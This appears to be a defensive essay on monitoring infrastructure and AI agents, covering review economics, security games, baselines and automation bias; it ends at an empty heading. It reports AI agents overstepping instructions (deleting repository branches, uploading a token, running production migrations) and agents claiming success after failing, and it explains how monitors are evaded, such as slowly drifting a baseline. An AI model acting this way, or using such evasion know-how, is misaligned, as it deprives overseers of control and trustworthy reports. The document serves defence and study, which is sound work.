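*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates how many of a detector's alarms would be real at a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. Each day the installation has 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Lowering the catch rate to 70 percent would reduce that share only to 58 percent. But if the detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one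 harmless record in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit what a detector can achieve more than missed intrusions do.

Axelsson acknowledged that the two intrusions a day were an assumption. More recent evidence suggests that real attacks can be even harder to find among the alerts. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operations centre where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a true attack, even though the alerts had already passed through the centre's detection rules.

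The rarity of harm also makes a monitor that never raises an alarm look good. In the million-action example, it would be right about 999,990 actions. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a monitor, and a role's long record without alarms is weak evidence that anyone would notice harm.

This arithmetic is the best argument for taking roles into account. If a rule can set aside 990,000 actions that scheduled jobs fully explain, without setting aside any harmful ones, the analysts face 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. But if five of the ten harmful actions are among those set aside, the monitor can catch at most five, and the shorter list of alarms won't show that the others are missing.

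### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth making when:

chance of harm × chance of catching it × loss prevented > cost of the review

Suppose a backup agent sends a file to an address it has never used. If one such transfer in 1,000 is a theft, a reviewer would recognise 80 percent of thefts, and stopping one saves $50,000, then reviewing the transfer is worth $40 on average. At $60 an hour for a reviewer's time, a ten-minute check costs $10, so it is worth making. By the same calculation, reviewing an ordinary nightly read with a one-in-10-million chance of harm is worth less than half a cent, while even a ten-second glance costs about 17 cents.

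Nobody knows the chance of harm this precisely, but an administrator can use the same rule to work out how likely harm would have to be for a review to be worth its cost. For the transfer, that threshold is $10 / (0.8 × $50,000), or one in 4,000. An administrator can often judge whether an action is riskier than that without an exact figure. If more reviews pass the test than the budget allows, reviewers should start with those that save the most per minute.

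The rule uses the loss that a review would prevent, which may be much smaller than the whole loss. Someone who reviews a database deletion an hour after it happens can only prevent further deletions and start the recovery.

Similar reasoning applies to deciding whether to act on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when few users are attackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Waiting lets a defender gather more evidence, but it is suitable only when harm builds up slowly.

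### Review by role

A team that reviews by role decides what share of each role's actions to inspect. At best, it bases that choice on knowledge of what an account can reach, who can start it and how much its work varies. This method is also easy to explain, and a reviewer who handles only release jobs gets to know them well.

A review rate set for an account also applies to anyone who steals the account. HashiCorp's release bot still had its usual role when it uploaded code for stealing secrets.

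### Review everything equally

Reviewing every account at the same rate means an adversary can't find one that is reviewed less, and it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of risk. But it spreads human reviewers' effort thinly. If they pick 1,000 of the million actions at random each day, they will find one of the ten harmful ones about once every 100 days.

AI monitors make it possible to inspect every action. Anthropic has made this the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an AI classifier checks each tool call (a command or other step the agent tries to take) so that the user doesn't have to approve it. Each check takes little extra computing.

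Harmful actions by an agent can resemble ordinary infrastructure work. An engineering post by Anthropic gives examples from the company's incident log. Claude had deleted branches of a remote code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

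gu-log (2026), a blog, reports Anthropic's measurements. On 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent, and the full process wrongly flagged only 0.4 percent. The reduction in false alarms came at a price, because the share of invented data thefts that got through rose from 1.8 to 5.7 percent. The full process also missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9 and 30 percent.

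A false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent would still mean 4,000 false alarms in a million actions, enough to overwhelm a team of analysts. In Claude Code, however, a false alarm blocks one of the agent's actions and need not take up an analyst's time, which makes reviewing every action much more practical.

The share of harmful actions that a classifier catches also depends heavily on the task. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81 percent, and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. Both sets of figures describe early versions, which Anthropic may have improved. An organisation that relies on such a monitor should test it on its own agents' work, including cases where the right and wrong targets look alike.

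### Review by possible damage

Reviewers can start with the actions that would do the most damage if they turned out to be harmful, whoever performs them. They would check a release that reaches every customer before a report that five managers read. Possible damage is usually easier to estimate than the chance of harm, because it depends on what the account can reach and not on anyone's intentions.

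But damage alone is a weak guide to which alerts are real. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets in which the real alerts were already known. It compared severity, the rating a detection rule's author gives the rule, with a combined score that also rose when one machine set off several different kinds of alert within about an hour, or many alerts within a minute.

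One dataset contained 9,186 alerts, of which 44 were real. An analyst who reviewed the top tenth ranked by combined score would have found 43 of the real alerts, compared with an average of 28.6 when ranked by severity. In another dataset, with 51 real alerts among 1,819, the analyst would have found 50 by combined score and an average of 7.7 by severity. Uetz and colleagues set the score's weights for each dataset using only the other seven, so the weights were not fitted to the data they were tested on.

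They deliberately left out adjustments for particular machines or users because they considered such adjustments largely subjective. So on these datasets, reviewers could have found nearly all the real alerts without any information about roles. Frequency and regularity, two common reasons for trusting routine work, also did badly: neither an alert's rarity nor its irregular timing was significantly better than chance as a guide on its own, although both helped in some datasets.

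These results may be better than an ordinary operations centre would get. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users. The eighth came from a real company, but its attacks were simulated. In one dataset, 98 percent of the alerts were real. Even in the dataset with 44 real alerts, their share of all alerts was about 50 times what the survey reports from practice.

The best ranking is also delayed, because an alert's score counts other alerts that arrive up to half an hour later. During the Akhter deletions, half an hour was long enough to lose about 50 databases. A version that used only earlier alerts could rank each alert immediately, but less accurately. Given one real and one false alert chosen at random, it would rank the real one higher about 75 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the slower version and 50 percent for guessing.

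### When an adversary can choose the role

Accidents don't depend on which accounts reviewers watch, but an adversary may choose accounts they watch less. A thief may hold keys to several accounts, and an insider may be able to send the same harmful change through more than one agent.

Suppose a release bot takes 400 actions a day, and one harmful action would cost $10,000. A reporting agent takes 100 actions a day, and a harmful one would cost $5,000. Reviewers can examine 260 actions a day. Because the bot has run for years and the reporting agent is new, the team reviews all of the reporting agent's actions and uses the remaining 160 reviews on the bot, covering 40 percent of its actions. An adversary who uses the bot would escape review 60 percent of the time, for an expected loss of $6,000.

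If the team instead reviews 60 percent of the bot's actions and 20 percent of the reporting agent's, it still makes 260 reviews. The expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 through the bot and 0.8 × 5 = 4 through the reporting agent, so the adversary gains nothing by switching accounts. Moving reviews from one account to the other would raise the expected loss through the account that gets fewer reviews, so no other split of the 260 reviews has a lower worst case.

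The table compares this split with the other policies. Its last column covers the case where one of the 500 actions is faulty by accident, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one.

| Policy | Reporting agent reviewed | Release bot reviewed | Expected loss if an adversary picks the account | Expected loss from an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the bot's role | 100% | 40% | 6 | 4.8 |
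| Review everything equally | 52% | 52% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Most damaging first | 0% | 65% | 5 | 3.8 |
| Equal loss by either route | 20% | 60% | 4 | 4 |

Reviewing the most damaging actions first works best against accidents, but it does worse than equal review against an adversary because it leaves the reporting agent unwatched. The balanced split does only 0.2 worse than the damage-first policy if the harm is accidental, and 1 better if it is deliberate. A team that can't tell which it faces therefore has good reason to choose the balanced split.

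The calculation assumes that there is only one harmful action, that a review always catches it in time, and that every review takes equally long. It also assumes that the adversary can use either account and knows the percentages, but not which actions reviewers will pick.

Some of these assumptions greatly affect the expected loss. If reviewers recognised only half of the harmful bot actions, perhaps because the code is hard to read, even using all 260 reviews on the bot would leave an expected loss of 6.75. Training the reviewers would then help more than moving reviews between agents. Tighter permissions can also reduce the loss more than a better split of reviews. If they halved the possible loss from a bot action, from 10 to 5, reviewing 52 percent of each agent's actions would leave an expected loss of 2.4.

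### Security games

This way of dividing reviews comes from the study of security games, in which a defender with limited resources commits to a plan for protecting several targets, and an attacker learns the plan and picks the best target. These are Stackelberg games, meaning that one player commits first and the other responds. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) surveys the field.

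In one of their examples, two guards protect four targets. At the most tempting target, an attacker gains 10 if no guard is there and loses 5 if one is. At the least tempting, the attacker gains or loses only 1. The best plan covers the most tempting target two-thirds of the time and the least tempting half the time. The least tempting target needs that much cover because the attacker loses so little if caught there. With the other two targets covered in the same way, the attacker gains nothing on average at any target.

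Police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use this reasoning in August 2007. They had too few officers to check every road into the airport at all times, and an attacker could have watched a fixed schedule for a few weeks and then avoided the checkpoints. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the program that drew up random schedules for checkpoints and later for dog patrols. The program gave each location a different probability, based on the possible damage and on the chance that a checkpoint there would catch an attacker.

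Officers could override the schedule, but the program warned them if their changes made it much worse, for example by repeatedly ruling out a checkpoint that should have been used often. A review team could use a similar warning, because managers who exempt busy bots one at a time may never notice how far the plan has moved from the one they approved.

*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) also applied these games to records of computer use. It studied Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff opened patient records about 1.8 million times on a working day and set off more than 30,000 alerts. An employee who wanted to snoop could choose whose record to open, and so partly choose which kind of alert to set off, much as an adversary chooses among accounts.

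Yan and colleagues compared several audit plans on 28 days of the hospital's data. The plan that always began with the most damaging type of alert tended to do very poorly, because a simulated snooper could predict which types the auditors would never reach. Their own plan, which randomized the order and capped the time spent on each type, did much better. With enough budget to check about a quarter of the alerts in the study, it deterred every simulated snooper.

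That success depended on the snoopers having something to lose. In the model, they faced a fixed penalty for getting caught, and Yan and colleagues admit that they chose the values for convenience. A hospital employee may fear losing a job, but a thief with a stolen key risks little more than losing the key. The release-bot example therefore includes no penalty and counts only the loss that reviews prevent.

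Where penalties do work, they reduce the number of checks needed. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) considers benefit applicants who may claim the wrong category to receive more. Suppose two categories pay $1,000 and $2,000, and the penalty for a false claim is $4,000. Checking 12.5 percent of claims in the lower category and 37.5 percent in the higher one makes a false claim worth $500 on average in either, so a dishonest applicant gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

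In their model, Das and colleagues found no advantage in changing the rates after seeing how many people had claimed in each category, but the model has so many applicants that chance variations cancel out. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) criticises earlier work on alerts for fixing priorities before anyone knows how many alerts will arrive. The criticism applies to infrastructure agents, whose workload can double on a day with an urgent fix. If the release bot took 800 actions and the team kept to its usual 240 reviews, coverage would fall from 60 to 30 percent. The team should watch the percentages and have extra reviewers available for busy days.

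Both the airport program and the balanced split assume that an adversary may know the plan. *Audit Games* (2013) makes this a principle, comparing audits to encryption methods, which should stay secure even when everyone knows how they work. A team can therefore publish its review rates, as long as nobody can predict which actions it will review. Research on overseeing AI models that may be untrustworthy must also account for this shortage of reviewers.

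### Random checks

Random checks are most useful against harm that takes several steps. If each action has an independent 10 percent chance of review, reviewers have only a 10 percent chance of seeing a harmful act that takes one step, but about a 72 percent chance of seeing at least one step of an act that takes 12. For *n* steps and a review rate *p*, the chance of seeing at least one step is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

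Reviewers may see a harmful step without recognising it as harmful. If they recognise half of the harmful steps they see, the chance of catching at least one falls to 46 percent. It falls further if most of the steps look innocent on their own.

The 72 percent figure also assumes that steps are picked independently, which is often not the case in practice. If the system picks one run in ten and sends all of its steps for review, a harmful run of 12 steps has only a 10 percent chance of being reviewed. However, picking whole runs lets the reviewer see how the steps fit together. A team could instead pick steps at random and let the reviewer open the rest of the run whenever a step looks odd.

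The same problem arises if reviewers work only on weekday mornings and never go back over the night's actions, or if the log is missing for one of the agent's machines. In either case, all 12 steps may go unreviewed. Reviewers can also repeat their errors. Someone who accepts the first step because a backup account performed it will probably accept the next one for the same reason, so several reviews may be worth little more than one.

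The system that selects actions for review should run outside the agent's control, and the agent's account should not be able to read the selections in advance. Reviewing every tenth action is easier to organise, but it is a fixed schedule like the one the airport police gave up.

Random checks also give a team its only unbiased sample of the actions that its other rules don't select for review. Suppose reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen actions from a role they consider safe and find nothing wrong. The failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of actions checked, so up to 1 percent of that role's actions might be harmful. If the role takes 400 actions a day, that would be four harmful actions daily. A clean sample of this size can rule out frequent harm, but not the rare harm that matters most here.

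### When review comes too late

Reviewers with a 72 percent chance of seeing at least one step may prevent much less than 72 percent of the damage. Even if every review takes place before its step runs, and reviewers always recognise harm and stop the agent, an average of 6 or 7 of the 12 steps will still go through, because the first reviewed step may come late or not at all.

If reviews take place the next morning, all 12 steps go through. In HashiCorp's case, GitHub ran the bots' malicious code as soon as it arrived, so a review the next day could not have kept the secrets from leaking. The company could still have used the review to find out which secrets to replace, and replacing them quickly might prevent a malicious release.

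The timing of a review should depend on how easily someone can undo the action. Reviewers can check report entries in the next day's sample, since a wrong entry is easy to correct. An agent should wait for approval before publishing a release, deleting a database or sending a file to a new address, as long as such actions are rare enough for reviewers to keep up.

Suppose 5 of the release bot's 400 daily actions publish software, and a harmful action among the other 395 could cause a loss of at most 3. The team holds the 5 publishing actions until someone has reviewed them, which leaves 255 reviews for everything else. It can then review about 47 percent of the bot's other actions and 68 percent of the reporting agent's. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected loss through either agent falls from 4 to about 1.6, with the same total number of reviews.

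## Telling a routine action from one that only looks routine

A reviewer may consider an infrastructure agent's action routine because it happens often, because the account has permission for it, or because an approved task calls for it. Frequency and permission are weak reasons to close an alert. An approved task is a better reason, provided the action does what the task requires.

### Three meanings of "routine"

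Suppose a project ended in March and its script still copies the customer database to a test server every night. The copying is frequent and permitted, but no task needs it. An intruder who set up a nightly upload would produce the same pattern within a few weeks.

An agent may restore a server after a disk failure only once in three years, and its account may not have permission to write to the replacement machine until someone grants it. But an approved task clearly calls for the restore. A monitor that looks only for unusual activity will flag the restore and ignore the nightly copy.

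An action can also be frequent but not permitted, such as a job's hourly attempt to open a folder it lost access to last year. HashiCorp's bots, by contrast, had permission to push code, but no release or documentation task required the code they pushed.

Permission is an especially weak guide when an agent takes many steps. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome that nobody approved. For example, an agent may have good reasons to read customer records, compress files and upload reports to a supplier. If it does all three in a row, the supplier may receive the customer list.

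*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same instruction to delete a file can be cleanup or sabotage, depending on who gave it and what the agent is supposed to be doing. The paper concludes that whether an action is secure depends on its context, and on this view no list of dangerous commands can be enough.

### Checking purpose and effect

To find out whether a task really calls for an action, a reviewer can ask five questions in this order:

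1. Who or what requested the action?
2. Which approved change or scheduled job does it serve?
3. What does it touch?
4. Where does the data go?
5. Does the result match the stated purpose?

The answers should come from records the agent can't alter, because a job's name and the agent's explanation of what it is doing are only claims to check. A system can often answer the questions about the request, the task and the target before the action runs, but it can see the result only afterwards.

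Siu and colleagues propose four similar checks, none of which covers results. The checks describe what a monitor would need to know, and they accept that perfect versions may not exist. The scheduler's log usually shows what started a script, but the real request behind an AI agent's action may be a sentence in a document it read while working.

At 2 a.m., a backup agent starts copying files to an address it has never used. The scheduler's log shows that the usual job started on the usual server, which makes a stolen key less likely but doesn't explain the address. The configuration history shows that a storage administrator changed the destination on Friday, and a change request approved by a colleague describes a move to a new vault. The reviewer compares the address in the request with the one in the network log, then checks that the job is copying the same folders as before.

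The address belongs to a large cloud provider, but CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), a guide to detecting intruders who use a network's own tools, warns that anyone can rent addresses from such a provider, including attackers. The reviewer therefore checks that the storage belongs to the company's own account and has someone restore a few files from the new vault. If the network log shows 100 GB leaving but the vault is empty, the files went somewhere else.

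One afternoon, a log cleaner that normally removes records more than 30 days old deleted two hours of that morning's records from a single server. An administrator had started it by hand and gave a full disk as the reason. There was no change request, which is common in an emergency. But someone who needed space would normally delete the oldest records first, and this deletion freed 40 MB on a disk that already had 200 GB free.

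The result doesn't match the stated purpose, so the reviewer should find out what happened on that server during the missing two hours. This will be much easier if the records reached a central store before the cleaner deleted them.

A release bot pushes a new branch, and a job on it labeled as a documentation check requests the keys that sign the company's software. The bot used its own valid token, so the reviewer has to find out what prompted the bot to act. If nobody has approved a release, no task calls for a signature, and checking documentation doesn't require a signing key.

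The reviewer has to judge a job before it receives a key, because nobody can call back a key once it has leaked. The system should withhold the key until it has matched the job to an approved release. After the HashiCorp theft, ThreatRoundup advised defenders to catch any workflow that collects all of a repository's secrets as soon as someone pushes the workflow. It expects the attackers to change their file names and servers next time.

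Answering these questions by hand takes too long for most actions. A team can automate much of the work by having the scheduler attach a job number and a change number to everything it starts. A monitor can then look up both numbers and send a reviewer only the actions that lack a match.

### Intruders who live off the land

Intruders who "live off the land" use the administration tools already on a network instead of bringing their own malware. Their commands resemble an administrator's, and the tools have genuine digital signatures.

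CISA and its partner agencies say the technique works partly because many organisations have no baseline, a record of usual behaviour against which a monitor can compare new actions. CISA's red teams, which attack networks with permission to test them, often found that analysts couldn't recognise abnormal activity because they lacked a baseline. Other organisations had too many alerts. Service accounts and vulnerability scanners perform so many privileged, suspicious-looking actions that they can "drown analysts in log events" unless someone categorises them.

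The guide also describes role-based trust in tools. It identifies a common misconception that a legitimate administration tool is safe to allow everywhere. The red teams found overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a Microsoft program that runs commands on other machines. These exceptions existed because administrators use the program regularly, but intruders can also use them to move from machine to machine.

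The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In February 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* reported signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. It relied mainly on valid accounts and built-in tools. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen logins outside working hours to keep from setting off alerts.

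One of the group's main targets was the database of accounts and scrambled passwords on the servers that control logins. Windows locks the database file while the server is running, so the group often took a snapshot of the disk and copied the file from there. Backup programs take snapshots too. In one network, the group probably copied the database from three servers over four years, far too rarely to show up as a rise in activity.

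Asking about purpose and effect separates the two uses better. A backup snapshot comes from a scheduled job, and the copy goes to the vault. The intruders' copies came from no such job and turned up in temporary folders, where the advisory recommends looking. CISA's guide recommends combining records of the command, the files it created, the privileges it used and any network connections at the time. A rule that matches a command's exact text is easy to evade because Windows accepts shortened versions of some commands.

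Volt Typhoon also deleted selected log records. The advisory therefore recommends investigating every time the Windows security log is cleared, since organisations generally don't clear it. A company whose cleanup process empties that log every night can't use this advice, because an intruder clearing the log would look like the routine cleanup. It would do better to let Windows overwrite the oldest records, so that a cleared log would again be suspicious.

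This guidance draws on real intrusions and on tests of working networks, so it is good evidence of how intruders stay hidden. It doesn't measure how many intruders a baseline would have caught, and the agencies say their recommendations are not foolproof.

### Building a baseline

The first step is to choose what to record. CISA says automated tools should be predictably limited by time of day, source and destination machines, and the accounts they can affect. For administrators, it adds the usual commands and their order. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) finds that researchers also record how data moves between steps and the context in which an agent acts. A baseline for the invented backup agent might be that it starts between 2:00 and 2:15, reads from 40 servers, runs three programs in a fixed order, and sends 90 to 110 GB to one vault.

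A baseline needs to record exact destinations. The malicious code in tj-actions fetched a script from GitHub's own service for sharing snippets of code, according to Sharma. If the baseline had recorded only "connects to GitHub", the fetch would have looked routine. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested detectors on AI agents and on ordinary programs that behaved the same way but contacted different services. Rules based on behaviour couldn't tell them apart, but a detector that identified the service could. The test was small, with 12 agents and nine harmless workloads.

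Next, the monitor compares each account with others that do the same job. If backups double in size on all 40 servers, the cause is probably a new setting. If they double on only one, someone should look at that server. A new server has no history, so the monitor can use the group's record at first.

The monitor should also watch how much data the servers send in total. If each of the 40 servers sent an extra 2 GB to the vault, each might stay under its own limit, but the total would rise by 80 GB. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that separate monitoring systems miss these patterns because each agent looks normal on its own.

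The third step is to set thresholds, with a margin for amounts that vary from night to night. Even if ordinary activity exceeds each limit only one night in 100, a monitor with ten limits on each of 40 servers will raise about four false alarms a night. For events that should never happen, the monitor can flag every occurrence. CISA, for example, says to investigate any traffic that goes directly from a staff computer to a database that only the web server should contact.

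Finally, someone has to keep the baseline up to date. An approved change, such as the move to a new vault, should update only the entry it affects. If no approved change explains a difference, a person usually has to judge it. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), participants discussed automatically comparing software builds with past ones, but said that recognising which differences matter takes a developer's experience. They also discussed keeping all build data for the life of a project, which takes a lot of storage.

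### How baselines go wrong

Automatically updating a monitor's baseline can let an intruder change what counts as normal. Suppose a backup agent sends 100 GB a night, and the monitor raises an alarm when a night's total is more than 50 percent above the baseline. After each night, the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards the latest total. A thief who adds stolen files so that the total grows by 4 percent a night will never set off the alarm. After 30 nights, the agent is sending 324 GB a night, and about 2,800 GB of stolen data has left the company.

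If the baseline moves a share *a* of the way towards each new value, and the alarm sounds at a margin *m* above the baseline, then steady growth of less than *a* × *m* per night goes unnoticed. Here the limit is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent. A slower update lowers this limit but produces more false alarms when the work really changes.

Adding a fixed limit to the moving one would help. If the monitor also compared each night with the 100 GB that a person last approved, the same 50 percent margin would catch the thief on the eleventh night. The fixed limit would rarely need review if legitimate growth is slow. At 2 percent a month, the company's own data would cross it only in the 21st month, when someone could check the growth and approve a new figure.

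A baseline can also be wrong from the start. If a company began recording one in the third year of a five-year intrusion, the intruder's logins and snapshots would be recorded as normal, and the monitor might raise an alarm when the intruder left.

A baseline built only from successful runs, like the one *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses to detect agents' mistakes, can still include harmful activity. The malicious Trivy component, for example, stole secrets and then completed the scan. The safest source for a baseline is therefore the job's definition. The owner lists the machines, programs and destinations the job needs, then asks for an explanation of everything else in the logs. Comparing the server with a freshly built one also helps. CISA notes that regular inventories can reveal changes an intruder made before the organisation improved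 its logging.

### Using the role as a limit

An account's role can make monitoring stricter if the monitor uses it to predict what the account will do. A departure from the role is more informative when the role is narrower.

Suppose a thief using a stolen account would send data to a new address on 80 percent of days. Suppose also that a backup agent does so for legitimate reasons on one day in 10,000, and a general-purpose operations agent on one day in ten. A new address is then 8,000 times as likely during a theft as on an ordinary day for the backup agent, but only 8 times as likely for the operations agent. If either account has a one in 100,000 chance of being misused on a given day, a new address raises that chance to about 7 percent for the backup agent and about one in 12,500 for the operations agent.

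The same event deserves an immediate call in one case and perhaps a place in the random sample in the other. An analyst who closes the alert because "it's only the backup account" has drawn the wrong conclusion from the role. Backup accounts are predictable, so a new address should worry her more.

To use roles this way, a team can list what each role must do, what it may sometimes do, and what it should never do. A missing backup then raises an alarm, as does an unexpected one. Where possible, the administrator should set permissions that block whatever the role should never do. The list is most useful where permissions can't be that precise, as with a backup agent that must be able to read every file but should read each one only once a night.

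Splitting a broad account into several narrow ones makes each easier to predict. An intruder can still stay within a narrow role, much as Volt Typhoon may have kept to working hours. But if the backup account can be used only at 2 a.m., from one server and to one vault, an intruder who steals it has few ways to get the files out.

### Agents that vary their steps

Baselines fit AI agents more loosely than scripts, because an agent's steps vary from run to run. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), a paper on a standard for connecting AI models to tools, points out that users expect an agent to try another approach when one fails. A backup script that tried a different route after a refusal would be alarming, but an AI agent that did so may be making an ordinary attempt to finish the job. The paper also describes agents that do harm through valid, permitted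 steps, for example by exposing a secret while looking for a bug.

A baseline can allow for some of this variation. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses logs of an agent's past tool calls to learn which tools must come before others and which can come in any order. The system then cuts past runs into short pieces and uses an AI model to write down when each piece is appropriate. A clinic agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail the check for appropriateness, even if every step came in a familiar order.

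With one of the AI models that Liu and colleagues tried, the system caught 96 percent of a clinic agent's abnormal runs and 93 percent of a purchasing agent's. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the clinic agent's normal runs and 7 percent of the purchasing agent's. When the researchers stopped it from splitting the clinic runs into pieces, the share of its alarms that were real fell from 97 to 65 percent.

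The method also caught 132 of 140 anomalies planted in a company's working system for finding security flaws, but no false-alarm rate is reported for that test. It is weaker if an intruder is already present, because new data can add to the relationships it has learned but can't remove any. A malicious run that got into the training logs would presumably remain part of the baseline.

A monitor can check whether an action serves its task without a history of normal runs. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) had an AI model judge whether each step of a computer-use agent, which clicks and types on a screen, served the user's request. Clumsy or exploratory steps could still pass. With the best model, the check caught 77 percent of the bad steps, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the good ones. An older method caught 96 percent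 of the bad steps but flagged about 81 percent of the good ones.

In that test, 1,000 of the 2,264 steps were bad. If only one step in 1,000 were bad, about one alarm in 90 would be real. Such a check is therefore better suited to correcting steps automatically than to alerting an analyst. In separate live tests, Ning and colleagues' system corrected steps by explaining the problem to the agent and letting it try again. The system cut the success rate of attacks by more than 90 percent without reducing the agent's success on ordinary tasks.

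*AgentTracer* (2026) reports a lower false-alarm rate for a similar check. In 100 runs without an attack, the check wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.5 percent. It also flagged 25 other steps that were real departures from the task, which suggests that agents stray fairly often even without an attacker.

Short failures are harder to catch. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) studied agents' mistakes, not attacks, in live runs. At the same false-alarm rate, its monitor caught 57 percent of failures in one set of runs and 38 percent in another. The difference almost disappeared when the monitor had the same number of steps to observe after the failure began in both sets. Such a monitor has very little to observe when an agent deletes a database in one step.

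Omissions are even harder to spot, because a run that skips a step can look much like a normal one. *Structural Baselines Matter* cites a test in which AI judges looked for runs where the agent had failed but reported success. The best combination of judge and prompt could tell a false success from a real one at most 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Someone reviewing a backup should therefore restore a file from it rather than rely on the agent's report.

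No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to give both detection and false-alarm rates for baselines on AI agents that run backups, collect logs or build releases. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent are probably the closest, but they come from a classifier that judges each action rather than from a baseline. The 2026 survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* found no method in the papers it reviewed that directly detects abnormal behaviour while an agent works. The closest it found was monitoring how agents use their tools.

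An organisation can measure its monitor's detection and false-alarm rates by planting harmless departures from routine, such as backing up dummy files to an unused address it owns, deleting a test record, or skipping a verification step. It should count how many of these the monitor flags, and how many ordinary runs the monitor flags over the same period.

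## Keeping the role label from swaying the reviewer

An analyst may close an alert about a backup account that she would have pursued if it had been about a sales employee. Real incidents seldom show whether this happened, because nobody knows what she would have done had the label been different. An experiment can test for it by keeping the action the same and changing only the label. Researchers have run experiments much like this on AI models that review code. For people, the closest evidence is on two related habits: missing rare things and deferring to a system that is usually right.

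### People miss what they rarely see

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search computer displays for a target and varied how often it appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Later experiments found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms and road hazards.

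People miss even rarer targets more often. Players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted those 30 only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time.

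These experiments didn't involve role labels, but someone who reviews only backup alerts may go years without seeing a theft, much like a person searching displays that almost never contain a target. Specialising teaches a reviewer what normal backups look like, but it may also make her more likely to miss a bad one. The size of the effect may not carry over, because searching a picture for a few seconds is very different from reading a log for ten minutes.

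Making people search more carefully has done little to help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people where they hadn't looked. Studies disagree about whether having a second person repeat the search helps.

Planted targets worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in 10 percent of the displays. They added 50 displays in one part of the experiment, at least half of them with a T, and told the students afterwards whether a T had been there. The students then found more of the real targets, without a significant rise in false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted it. A team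 that plants only examples of uploads to new addresses may therefore do little to help its reviewers notice a deleted log.

### People defer to systems that are usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion despite evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

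*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. These figures come without unaided ratings for comparison, so part of each gap may be due to correct suggestions helping the radiologists. Still, the radiologists had seen only ten correct suggestions before the errors could begin, while an infrastructure agent may have completed thousands of uneventful runs.

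*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* reports another experiment, in which readers gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. The drop is much smaller than in the mammography experiment, but the tasks differed too much to attribute this to readers giving their own diagnosis first. The experiment does show that some people abandon a correct judgement even after committing to it.

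Evidence from people who work with AI agents is thinner. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 14 expert interviews, reports that operators review an agent's output less critically as it proves useful.

### AI reviewers and the author's reputation

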